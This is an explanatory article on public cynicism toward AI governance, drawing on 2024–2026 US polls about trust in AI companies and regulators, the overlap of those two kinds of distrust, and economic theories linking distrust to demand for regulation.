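# Public cynicism toward AI governance and its effect on safety policy

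## What does it mean to be cynical about AI governance?

AI governance consists of the laws, agencies, standards and company policies that control how firms build, test and release artificial intelligence. People who are cynical about it believe that those who run it, in companies or in government, claim to protect the public while serving their own interests. Political scientists have debated cynicism toward politicians since at least the 1970s. For AI, this debate matters mainly for safety measures, which are rules meant to prevent serious harm. They include required testing, independent review, disclosure of results, the power to block a release, slowdowns and bans.

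Many Americans appear to want more regulation of AI while doubting that their government can regulate it effectively. In February 2026, 67% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had little or no confidence in the US government to do so. Over roughly the same weeks, 65% of adult citizens surveyed for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. The samples differ, but if both figures hold for the country, at least roughly a third of Americans hold both opinions. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, found a similar pattern in older US and British surveys, with broad support for regulation but little trust in either companies or governments to carry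 it out alone.

People can doubt that AI is governed well and still want it governed, just as they can think their local police are badly run and still want police. But the reasons for their doubt matter, and people use the word "distrust" for several different attitudes.

### Distrust, skepticism and cynicism

Distrust is the expectation that an institution will not do its job competently or in the public's interest. *Versatile citizens* (Adriaansen, 2011) separates distrust of politicians' competence from distrust of their reliability, which covers honesty, keeping promises and acting in the public interest. For example, someone may think an AI regulator's staff are honest but incapable of judging the systems they inspect.

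Skepticism is milder than cynicism. A skeptic withholds trust until there is evidence, and can be won over by good conduct. The political scientist Pippa Norris places skepticism between two errors, credulous trust and a blanket suspicion that she calls cynical mistrust. In her summary of her book *In Praise of Skepticism*, a skeptical judgment is a reasonably accurate prediction of how an institution will behave, based on its record and on the safeguards against dishonesty. Low trust can therefore be correct. In *Trust in Government Redux*, Norris (2022) compared survey answers from about 80 societies with expert ratings of how well each was governed. In countries with a free press, people trusted government more where the experts rated it better, but she found no such relationship in countries that censor the news.

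Cynicism is the belief that an institution's stated public purpose hides a selfish one, so that its words and promises count for little. Cappella and Jamieson (1996), in *News Frames, Political Cynicism, and Media Cynicism*, contrasted healthy skepticism with corrosive cynicism and found that news stories built around strategy and conflict could activate the cynical response. As Adriaansen explains it, reporters who attribute every political act to personal advantage teach their audience to do the same. When a company publishes an unflattering safety test, a skeptic has a reason to think slightly better of the company, whereas a cynic wonders what it stands to gain.

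Scholars disagree about what counts as cynicism. Adriaansen also includes strong distrust of competence, and places trust and cynicism at opposite ends of one scale. Schyns and Nuus (2008) think that cynicism is more than distrust because it adds hostility and contempt. For Norris, cynics are mistaken by definition, because they underestimate how well institutions perform. The narrower sense, a belief about motive, suits the study of AI policy better because motive determines whether a safety promise is worth anything. It also leaves open whether cynics are right, as they sometimes are.

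Cynicism is also not entirely fixed. In a panel of 703 Dutch citizens before the 2006 election, Adriaansen and two colleagues found that news about policy substance lowered cynicism among people aged 18 to 34, but not among older people. They found no effect of strategy-centered news, which counts against the simplest version of Cappella and Jamieson's account.

### What a survey question can pick up

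Pew asked how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI "effectively" and in companies to develop and use it "responsibly", with answers ranging from "a great deal" to "none". A respondent could answer "none" to the first question because they think regulators are honest but lack expertise, or because they think industry has corrupted them. The word "effectively" also invites complaints about ability, while "responsibly" invites complaints about conduct. At least some of the doubt about government concerns ability. In a 2023 survey that Dreksler and colleagues review, 63% of Americans said that regulators understood emerging technologies too poorly to regulate them well.

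In *The Skeptical American*, Cook and Gronke (2004) tested whether the standard survey question about trust in government separates cynics from skeptics. In the spring of 2002, they surveyed 1,059 Americans by telephone, asking the standard question of how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. They also used a new scale, on which zero meant a strong expectation that the government would do the wrong thing, ten meant a strong expectation that it would do the right thing, and five meant neither. On the standard question, 54% gave a low answer, but on the new scale only 23% placed themselves below five, and another 28% chose five. People who gave the lowest answer to the standard question ranged from active distrust to the neutral midpoint on the new scale. Cook and Gronke concluded that the usual questions lump cynics together with skeptics, and that researchers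 had greatly exaggerated American cynicism.

The first conclusion is sound. The second is weaker, because 63% of those who answered another question in the same survey said that a few big interests "looking out for themselves" ran the government. Many of these people evidently suspected selfish motives without expecting the government to do wrong, so even the improved scale does not measure cynicism itself.

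Questions about motive come closer to measuring cynicism. *Distrust in Leaders, Faith in Rules* (Goldberg, Norton and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans in December 2025 about politicians' motives and, separately, about their grasp of what policies do. Some 69% said that politicians act mostly for themselves, and 60% said that politicians understand the consequences of their policies poorly. For AI, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked why AI companies propose regulations for their own industry. In response, 43% said the proposals mainly served the companies and 9% said they mainly protected the public. The cynical answer to this question describes companies shaping rules to block competitors, which leaves no good option for someone who suspects them of wanting weak rules. Neither survey's question is about the officials who would regulate AI, since Verasight's covers only companies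 and the one from Goldberg and colleagues covers politicians in general.

Evidence of low confidence is therefore evidence of distrust, but does not by itself show cynicism. Some of the distrust clearly changes with events, which a settled belief that all officials are selfish would not do. According to Pew Research Center, lack of confidence in government regulation of AI fell among Republicans and rose steeply among Democrats between 2024 and 2026, during a period when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

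### Four combinations of trust

What people want from policy depends partly on whom they trust to carry it out. They may prefer binding rules, which are legal duties backed by enforcement, or voluntary commitments, which are safety promises that companies aren't legally required to make and may drop. They may also differ on how much to leave to an official's judgment. A person can trust both companies and regulators, only companies, only regulators, or neither, and each of these four positions comes with demands that a reasonable person might make.

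| | Trusts regulators | Distrusts regulators |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts AI companies** | Shared control: companies help to write the standards, an agency supervises, promises fill the gaps | Self-regulation: voluntary commitments and few new laws |
| **Distrusts AI companies** | A strong agency with wide discretion to inspect, license and block releases | Dual distrust: fixed legal duties, outside testers, courts, private overseers, or hardly any new law |

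Dual distrust, which means distrusting both AI companies and government regulators, is the position from which it is hardest to infer what policy someone wants. One person might want a statute that leaves officials little to decide, such as a flat duty to publish safety tests. Another might agree with *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), in which a law professor argues that large technology firms can be expected to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and officials to enforce those rules selectively. He would rely on courts and the existing general law of fraud, contract and injury, and rarely pass new technology statutes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar concern about a central AI regulator but proposes private oversight. These specialists' arguments show that distrust of both sides can lead a careful thinker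 toward less regulation as well as more, but they aren't evidence of how many ordinary people share them. Some people who distrust both sides will give up on the subject.

The grid also doesn't show degrees of confidence. In Pew's survey, 20% had "some" confidence in the government and 25% had "some" in companies, and the size of every cell depends on whether an analyst counts these people as confident.

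### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In the classic account, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Carpenter and Moss (2013), quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, set a stricter test: regulation must be directed away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single rule that happens to please companies does not qualify. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in a Senate subcommittee's 2023–2024 hearings on AI oversight overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This gave the industry an opportunity to influence policy but does not prove capture.

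The harder part of the test is determining the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Capture would then mean policy that serves industry at the expense of those statutes' aims. Congress has not legislated on much of AI safety, so accusations of capture there are harder to prove or refute by this standard.

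Regulatory capture can lead to more regulation or less. In the older account, established firms seek regulation because costly rules keep competitors out. In corrosive capture, industry pressure weakens or prevents regulation. Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. A cynic who fears the older kind has a reason to oppose a new AI licensing law, while one who fears corrosive capture has a reason to demand it.

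### Three hypotheses

Commentators variously conclude that public cynicism helps industry capture regulators, entrenches inaction, or increases demand for binding rules. Researchers can test each claim as long as they separate predictions about what people think from predictions about what they do and what becomes law.

| Hypothesis | Individual opinion | Political behavior | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
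| **Capture** | Cynical people are less willing to give a regulator money and powers | They leave hearings and consultations to industry | Industry pressure weakens rules or bends them toward established firms |
| **Inaction** | Cynical people favor rules when asked but expect nothing to come of them | They seldom vote, write or campaign on the issue | Bills stall even where industry pressure is light |
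| **Binding rules** | Cynical people prefer legal duties to company promises | They reward politicians who back strict rules | Enforceable duties replace voluntary commitments |

The capture hypothesis assumes that an agency needs public backing to stand up to a rich industry, and that people who think the agency is already bought will not provide it. In *Spiral of Cynicism*, Jamieson and Cappella link the media's focus on the game of politics to citizens' failure to vote. Inaction can follow without anyone plotting it, because legislators lose nothing by waiting if they don't hear from voters. However, Schyns and Nuus point out that cynics may be involved in politics, unlike people who are estranged from it altogether. The case for the binding-rules hypothesis is that people who think a company's promises are worthless have more reason than anyone else to want a law that the company cannot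 drop.

Stalled legislation is consistent with both capture and inaction. Telling them apart requires evidence that industry acted and that its action changed the result. High support for strict rules in a poll is even less conclusive. It is consistent with the binding-rules hypothesis, but the inaction hypothesis also predicts it if the issue has low salience, meaning that it matters little to people when they vote or act.

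All three effects can occur together. One cynical citizen may campaign for a strict law while an equally cynical neighbor stays at home. The effects may also follow one another. Disbelief in company promises could raise demand for a law, weak participation could then delay it in the legislature, and after it passes, industry could shape the details without outside scrutiny.

### What survey evidence can show

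Much of the evidence comes from three kinds of survey study. One kind, the correlational survey, shows that two attitudes go together. After adjusting for age, education, party and other traits, Goldberg and colleagues estimate that just over 50% of people with high pessimism about politicians strongly agree that political rules should protect people whichever party governs, compared with 34% of those with low pessimism. They write that pessimism strengthens support for such rules, but their design cannot establish this. Some unmeasured trait could produce both attitudes, and Norris warns that surveys taken at a single moment cannot show which attitude causes the other.

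In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different versions of a question, so any difference in answers beyond chance must come from the wording. Verasight asked about a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Half the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a gap close to what chance alone could produce in samples of that size. Such experiments can isolate the effect of a name or an argument, but not the effect of cynicism built up over a lifetime, because researchers can't assign that at random.

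In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between policy packages that vary randomly in several features at once, such as who does the testing, who enforces the rules and how large the fines are. Their choices show how much each feature matters to them. Comparing trusting with distrustful respondents, however, gives only a correlation, because researchers don't randomly assign trust. The choices are also hypothetical, and a respondent who picks the stricter package may never vote on it.

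## How many people distrust both AI companies and regulators?

The main US surveys report how many people distrust AI companies and how many distrust the government as a regulator of AI, but not how many distrust both. Their totals imply that between 26% and 59% of American adults distrusted both in early 2026, and the true figure was probably 40% or more.

### What Americans told pollsters

The limits come from a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted February 17 to 23, 2026. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every adult has some chance of selection. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it.

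Many AI experts share these doubts, so ignorance of AI does not explain them. Pew put the same questions to the public and to AI experts in 2024. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 53% of the experts lacked confidence in the government and 55% lacked confidence in companies. Some 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms.

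Other polls give higher or lower figures, partly because they ask about different things. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The gap between 59% and 74% is not good evidence that distrust grew over the summer, because Quinnipiac asked about leaders and its poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. In a June 2026 CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% trusted AI developers only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. The nonprofit Fathom (2025) found more trust in companies when it interviewed 2,036 people in August and September 2025. In that survey, 50% trusted tech companies, while only 35% trusted the federal government to govern AI well.

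Wording matters at least as much for government. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 47% of the 3,605 adults Pew surveyed in March 2025 had little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively. When Pew asked about confidence in the US government instead, the share with little or none was 62% in 2024 and 67% in 2026. Opinion is unlikely to have improved by 15 points and then worsened by 20 in under two years. Some people who have little confidence in "the government" probably have more trust in "the U.S."

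Demand for rules is high in the same polls. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Since 74% distrusted the companies' leaders, at least 60% must have both distrusted them and supported the standards. When asked about the pace of development, 30% said US companies should stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% said companies should slow down.

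Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026. It found that 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before release. Slightly fewer, 81%, would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Party made little difference. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supported the blocking power. These figures probably overstate how settled opinions are, because every answer counted as support or opposition. When Verasight included a "not sure" option in other questions, a third or more of the sample chose it.

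The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The overall share was up from 65% of 1,330 people in the first survey, in February and March, but the rise is small enough to be chance. In both surveys, only 8% said the government had done too much. The question did not name any particular rule. People who answered "too little" were asking for more regulation, but they were also criticizing the government that would have to provide it.

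### Working out the overlap

In Pew's sample, 67% lack confidence in the government and 59% lack it in companies. These shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% of respondents must lack confidence in both. At most 59% do, because the overlap can't be larger than the smaller group.

These limits also imply that between 8% and 41% of adults distrust only the government, up to 33% distrust only companies, and up to 33% distrust neither. If dual distrust were at its minimum of 26%, every American adult would distrust at least one side. That is hard to believe, which is one reason to think the true figure is well above the minimum.

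The two kinds of distrust probably go together. If they were unrelated, about 40% of adults would hold both (59% of 67%). Someone who is wary of AI itself, or of large institutions in general, is likely to doubt both companies and government, which would raise the overlap. Ideology may lead some people to distrust only one, such as those who doubt government because they have faith in markets. The overall overlap seems most likely to be somewhat above 40%, but this is an estimate.

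The same calculation works for each party using figures from Pew Research Center, which counts independents who lean toward a party as its members.

| Group | Lack confidence in government | Lack confidence in companies | Distrust both: minimum | Distrust both: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, 2024 | 62% | 59% | 21% | 59% |
| All adults, 2026 | 67% | 59% | 26% | 59% |
| Republicans, 2024 | 70% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
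| Republicans, 2026 | 61% | 53% | 14% | 53% |
| Democrats, 2024 | 54% | 59% | 13% | 54% |
| Democrats, 2026 | 74% | 65% | 39% | 65% |

Rounding and sampling error could move any of these limits by a few points. Democrats appear more likely than Republicans to distrust both sides in 2026, but the totals alone cannot prove it, because every 2026 figure in the table is also consistent with, for example, 45% of each party distrusting both. The share of Democrats who distrust both very likely rose after 2024, but the totals cannot prove that either.

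A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from May 13 to 15, gives narrower limits for a slightly different pair of opinions (CBS News, 2026). Some 67% said that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately, and 78% said that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. At least 45% of adults must therefore have held both opinions. The share was at least 63% among Democrats and at most 47% among Republicans, so Democrats in this poll were clearly more likely to hold both. However, believing that a company wants more power isn't quite the same as distrusting it. Some respondents may see this as ordinary business ambition and still expect the company to behave responsibly.

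An analyst with Pew's individual responses could measure the overlap by counting the people who gave a distrustful answer to both questions. The analyst could also separate people with "not too much" confidence in either side from those with none at all, which matters if the second group behaves differently in politics, and check whether distrust of both is concentrated among the young, the poor or the politically inactive.

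### How much of the distrust is cynicism

The closest thing to a direct measure of cynicism is Verasight's June question about why AI companies propose regulations. In that poll, 43% saw mainly self-interest, 9% saw mainly concern for the public, and 15% saw the two motives as equal. The remaining 33% were unsure or said they lacked the information to judge. Among people who expressed a view, 64% gave the cynical answer. But a good or bad record could still sway the third of the public who had no settled opinion of the companies' motives.

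Adults under 30 looked the most cynical, with 53% choosing the cynical answer, compared with 39% of those aged 65 and over. About half of that gap exists because older people were more often unsure; among those who took a position, the shares were 71% and 64%.

The CBS News poll let people attribute several aims to AI companies, and most did. Seventy-eight percent said that the companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share said that they were seeking power. But 71% also said that the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% that they were trying to make tasks easier. At least 49% of adults must therefore have said that the companies were pursuing both power and scientific progress. Many of these respondents apparently thought that both aims were real, whereas a thorough cynic would treat the talk of science as a cover for seeking power.

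The public appears more cynical about what AI companies want from regulation than about what they want from their technology. That would be reasonable, since a company can profit by curing a disease but has less obvious reasons to propose a rule that would cost it money. The question format may also explain some of the difference, because CBS asked for a yes or no on each aim, while Verasight made people choose a single description.

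Americans do not see AI companies as exceptionally harmful. When Verasight asked about eight types of company, 37% said that AI companies did more harm than good and 27% said the opposite. The 37% figure is close to the 40% who said the same of oil and gas companies, and far below the figures for social media companies (51%) and tobacco companies (75%).

Many people may be expressing powerlessness as much as suspicion. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in May, found that 78% felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. It also found that 63% agreed that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations. Someone can hold both views without thinking that anyone lied about their motives.

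### The regulator or the president

Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats overtook Republicans in distrust of the government on AI. The share with little or no confidence in it fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. These changes largely canceled out, so the national figure rose by only five points. Pew ran the earlier survey in the summer and fall of 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and the later one a year into Donald Trump's second term.

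The obvious explanation is that people were judging the president. The United States has no single agency in charge of AI, so anyone asked about "the U.S. government" has to decide what to picture, and the president is its most visible part. Pew's survey took place in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, when officials had had little time to build a new record as regulators. It found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with only a third of Republicans, so Democrats had not turned against regulators in general.

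Trust in the government also fell on subjects unrelated to AI. After 2024, the share of Americans with substantial trust in federal information fell from 26% to 16% for health care and from 25% to 15% for jobs, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that trust in government information had also become more partisan since Trump's first term. Some of the distrust Pew measured therefore probably reflected a general judgment of the administration. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI itself in October 2026.

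The president's party can't fully explain this distrust, because majorities of both Democrats and Republicans lacked confidence in the government on AI in both 2024 and 2026. As the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, the share lacking confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Two surveys cannot show that the change of president caused all of this shift, especially as some people will have changed parties in between.

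Attitudes toward AI itself were changing too. Anderson and Bishop report that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 46% in 2023 to 51% in June 2025, while the Republican share fell by nine points to 50%. Lack of confidence in AI companies shifted in the same directions between 2024 and 2026, rising from 59% to 65% among Democrats and falling from 60% to 53% among Republicans. The president does not run these companies, although voters may have come to associate them with him. Rising concern about AI among Democrats and falling concern among Republicans would explain some of the movement on both questions.

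Other answers suggest that people can distrust an administration and still want the federal government to regulate AI. In the spring of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, with the rest unsure. Democrats chose the federal government more often than Republicans did, by 57% to 47%, even though Trump was president and most Democrats doubted the government's ability to regulate AI.

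The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and 24% of all respondents expected no difference, the largest share for any issue. Partisanship strongly affects opinions about who should run AI policy, though less than it affects opinions about immigration or inflation.

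A better survey would ask separately about the president, Congress, a named agency and its career staff. If Democrats' distrust centered on the president, their confidence would probably recover under a Democratic one, but a change of president would help less if they also distrusted the agency's staff. Pew's question cannot distinguish these cases, so its 67% is best read as a rating of the federal government in February 2026, not as a sign of lasting distrust of public regulation.

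### Relative and absolute trust

Despite low confidence in the government, more people wanted it to decide on AI safety than wanted companies to decide. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. The wording if anything favored the companies, because it gave a reason for choosing them, that they "understand the technology better than regulators", and none for choosing the government. In Verasight's breakdown by party, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose the government.

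Pew's questions measure absolute trust, or how much confidence someone has in a single institution, while Verasight's question measures relative trust by having respondents compare institutions. Someone who would rate their trust in the government at three out of ten and in AI companies at two out of ten distrusts both, but can still sensibly prefer the government.

Relative trust may matter more for policy than the overall level of trust. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) cites a 2015 study by Pitlik and Kouba suggesting that people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than they trust major companies. If so, people with a very low opinion of government could still support regulation, as long as their opinion of companies is even lower.

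However, when pollsters ask about each side separately, people often trust companies more than the government. In Pew's survey, more people lacked confidence in the government than in companies, and Fathom found a similar order. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gave AI companies a net score of −14 points (trust minus distrust) for using AI responsibly, and the federal government scored lower.

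The same ordering appeared in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, when Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans. In that survey, 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies to manage AI in the public's interest, and 26% had that much confidence in the federal government. The survey is now useful mainly as history, and even for 2018 it can't be used to learn much about how many people distrusted both. Each respondent rated only five of 15 institutions, chosen at random, so only about one in ten would have rated both.

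People may want the government to have the final say on AI even if they think it performs badly and rate companies higher. Pew asked about two different jobs, whether companies would develop AI responsibly and whether the government would regulate it effectively. Someone might think a restaurant's cook more competent than the local health inspector and still want the inspector to decide whether the kitchen is safe enough to open. People may also prefer the government because a company that decides whether its own product is safe has a conflict of interest, and because voters can remove a government but not a company's board.

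The comparison also depends on what people think each side might do to them. Voters in a June 2026 poll saw Big Tech as a greater threat to the country than big government (Fox News, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 2026). People may think companies are both more capable and more dangerous than the government, in which case the companies' competence is a reason to restrain them.

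People expressed weaker preferences when asked about a real dispute. Verasight ran its June survey while Anthropic, a leading AI company, was in a public dispute with the government over the safety of a new model. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. Republicans favored the government by 38% to 9%, and Democrats also favored it, despite their low confidence in the government on AI.

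The 49% who would give the government the final say are also far fewer than the 81% who would let it block a risky release. At least 32% of respondents therefore supported the blocking power without choosing the government as the final judge, and most of them were presumably unsure. The blocking question described a system already "found to pose a risk", without saying who would make that finding. Many people who would let the government act on such a finding may be less sure that it should make the finding itself.

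## Why would people who distrust government ask it to regulate?

Most Americans doubt that the federal government can regulate AI well, yet most would let it block the release of a risky system. Social scientists have long studied similar combinations in other policy fields, and their two main theories conflict. In a model that four economists published in 2010, distrust makes people want more regulation, even when they know that the officials in charge are corrupt. The political scientist Marc Hetherington argues that distrust of government lowers support for what government tries to do. Neither theory is about AI, and most of the evidence concerns wages, taxes, welfare and state ownership, not safety rules.

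### Why voters might prefer a corrupt regulator to none

*Regulation and Distrust*, by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, presents an economic model of why people in countries with bad governments ask for more government. The model begins with families, who raise their children to be either civic or uncivic. Only uncivic people harm strangers when they go into business.

In the model, adults either do routine work, which harms nobody and counts as zero, or start a business. A business yields between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and civic owners earn a tiny bonus. Uncivic owners harm everyone else by polluting, cheating or selling dangerous goods. Aghion and colleagues assume that this harm, *e*, is greater than 1, so an uncivic business always does more harm than it earns.

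Citizens then vote on whether to let anyone open a business or to require an official's permission. Officials are as likely to be civic as anyone else, and they can't tell which applicants are civic. A civic official turns everyone away to avoid admitting a harmful business. An uncivic official sells permits. If the bribe is *b*, the share of uncivic applicants who would earn enough to pay it is 1 − *b*, so the official's bribe income is proportional to *b*(1 − *b*) and peaks when the bribe is one half. Civic applicants refuse to pay. The only businesses that open belong to uncivic owners who meet an uncivic official and expect to earn more than one half.

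This system excludes every honest business and admits some dishonest ones, so it is hard to see at first why anyone would vote for it. The reason is that it also keeps out many dishonest businesses. Let α be the civic share of the population. Leaving out the tiny bonus, average output minus harm is

- without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − α)*e*
- with regulation: (1 − α)² × (3/4 − *e*) / 2

The table works these out for *e* = 2. The numbers are an illustration, not estimates for any country.

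| Civic share of the population | No regulation | Regulation by officials as honest as the public | Total ban on private business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, voters do better with regulation whenever fewer than about 73% of people are civic. If nobody is civic, every official takes bribes, but the bribe still deters the half of dishonest businesses that would earn the least, and the average loss falls from 1.50 to 0.63. A total ban would reduce it to zero. Citizens of such a society therefore want even more regulation than they have, even though they know the officials are corrupt.

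Regulation also affects whether families raise their children to be civic. In a regulated society, civic people earn nothing from business and take no bribes. Uncivic people can expect to gain (1 − α)/8 from business, after paying their own bribe, and another (1 − α)/4 from the bribes they collect as officials. If 20% of people are civic, being uncivic brings an advantage of 0.30. Families who expect to live in a corrupt, regulated society will therefore raise uncivic children, who do more harm and so give voters more reason to regulate. Where most people are civic, nobody votes for regulation, there are no bribes to collect, and the tiny bonus for honesty makes it the better choice. Each society drifts toward a stable outcome in which either everyone is civic and business is free, or everyone is uncivic and regulation is heavy.

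The honest outcome depends on the assumed bonus. Without it, families in an unregulated society would have no reason to prefer either upbringing. Aghion and colleagues got similar results from a version in which civic people produce more by cooperating, but that version also assumes that honesty is beneficial.

The point about voters is more robust, and it doesn't depend on the families or the two outcomes. People who distrust both business and government can reasonably ask for regulation if they expect business to do enough damage. If the damage were smaller, with *e* at 0.2 instead of 2, even a society with no civic people would do slightly better without its corrupt regulators (0.30 against 0.28). Two people with the same low opinion of companies and officials could therefore disagree about regulating AI because one thinks AI is dangerous and the other doesn't.

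### What the survey data show

Aghion and colleagues compared World Values Survey answers from up to 57 countries with the number of official steps an entrepreneur had to complete to open a business in each country in 1999. The survey asks whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one needs to be very careful. Distrust of strangers accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. Adjusted for income, education and population, their estimate implies that a country where 80% of people distrust strangers has about 77% more steps than one where 40% do.

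The relationship with employment law was weaker, partly because Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with rigid job protection. *Regulation and Distrust*, an earlier working paper by Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2009), found a much stronger relationship between distrust and state control of minimum wages across 21 richer countries. The correlation between distrust and regulation did not hold among poor countries.

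Public opinion followed a similar pattern. In surveys from the 1990s, about 92% of Russians, 82% of East Germans and 78% of Spaniards wanted the government to control wages by law, compared with less than half of people in the Nordic and English-speaking countries.

Comparisons between individuals in the same country are more useful here, because they separate distrust of strangers, companies and officials. One question asked whether people should provide for themselves or government should take more responsibility, on a scale from 1 to 10. The differences were small. People who distrusted strangers placed themselves 0.16 points closer to the government end than other people did, and those with no confidence in major companies placed themselves 0.20 points closer. For people with no confidence in civil servants, the difference was 0.03 points, which could easily be chance, so they were no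 less willing than others to give government more responsibility, even though civil servants would do the work.

In a 2006 survey of 28 formerly communist countries, people who distrusted their government were about 3 percentage points more likely than others to say that a planned economy might sometimes be preferable to a market economy. People who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 points more likely to say so.

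### What happened after socialism

Aghion and colleagues used the end of socialism in eastern Europe to test whether regulation affects trust. Under central planning, governments had prevented nearly all private business, and around 1990 they suddenly allowed it in societies where people trusted one another very little. The model implies that corruption should then rise, people should want the state to take back control, and trust should fall further.

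Corruption does seem to have risen. In the 2006 survey, 81% of households in these countries said it had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by about 8 points more in the former socialist countries than in established market economies. Support for government ownership of business also rose more there, although that difference was only marginally significant.

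The evidence on trust is weaker than Aghion and colleagues suggest when they write that their findings confirm all the model's predictions. Distrust of civil servants rose by more than 12 points relative to the market economies, but the smaller increases in distrust of companies (8 points) and strangers (2.5 points) were not statistically significant. Their best evidence is that distrust of strangers rose more among people aged 16 to 24 than among those over 65. That pattern is better explained by a model in which upbringing responds to incentives than by nostalgia among the old.

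Much else changed in these countries at the same time, including the political system, incomes and inequality. Aghion and colleagues adjusted for unemployment, growth and inequality and still found the shift in attitudes toward government control. But the collapse of communism and the economic slump happened together, so their effects can't be fully separated.

### Objections to the model

Regulation could also cause distrust, which would help explain the correlation between countries. People who have to pay bribes to get 15 permits will learn to distrust officials, and perhaps everyone else, whatever made their country adopt the permits. The model includes this effect too, so the correlation would appear even if distrust had no effect on what voters want. Economists often address this problem by finding an outside cause that affects only one side of the relationship. Aghion and colleagues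 considered using the legal systems that European colonizers brought with them, but rejected this because the colonizers may have brought their beliefs as well. They describe their evidence on public demand as consistent with distrust causing regulation, but not as proof of it.

Their main measure of regulation, the number of steps required to open a business, is also an odd way to test what the public wants. Requiring many steps protects existing businesses, and in the classic theory of capture those businesses ask for such rules. A country could therefore have heavy entry regulation and widespread distrust without voters having asked for the regulation. The survey answers about wages and government responsibility are better evidence of public demand, but they aren't about safety.

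In the model, people who distrust strangers want officials to protect them from business owners. The most damaging objection is that officials are strangers too. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, tested whether people distinguish between the two groups. They used answers from more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries between 1990 and 2008, and combined three questions, on state ownership, government responsibility and the harm done by competition, into a score from 0 to 1. On its own, trust in strangers had no detectable relationship with this score. People who distrusted strangers had, on average, almost exactly the same confidence in major companies as in the state.

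Confidence in the institutions themselves was more informative. People with no confidence in major companies scored about 0.09 higher on support for intervention than otherwise similar people with a great deal of confidence in them. People with no confidence in the state scored about 0.02 lower than people with a great deal, a difference that could be chance. Taken together, these differences imply that someone with no confidence in either would support intervention slightly more than someone with a great deal of confidence in both, scoring about 0.07 higher.

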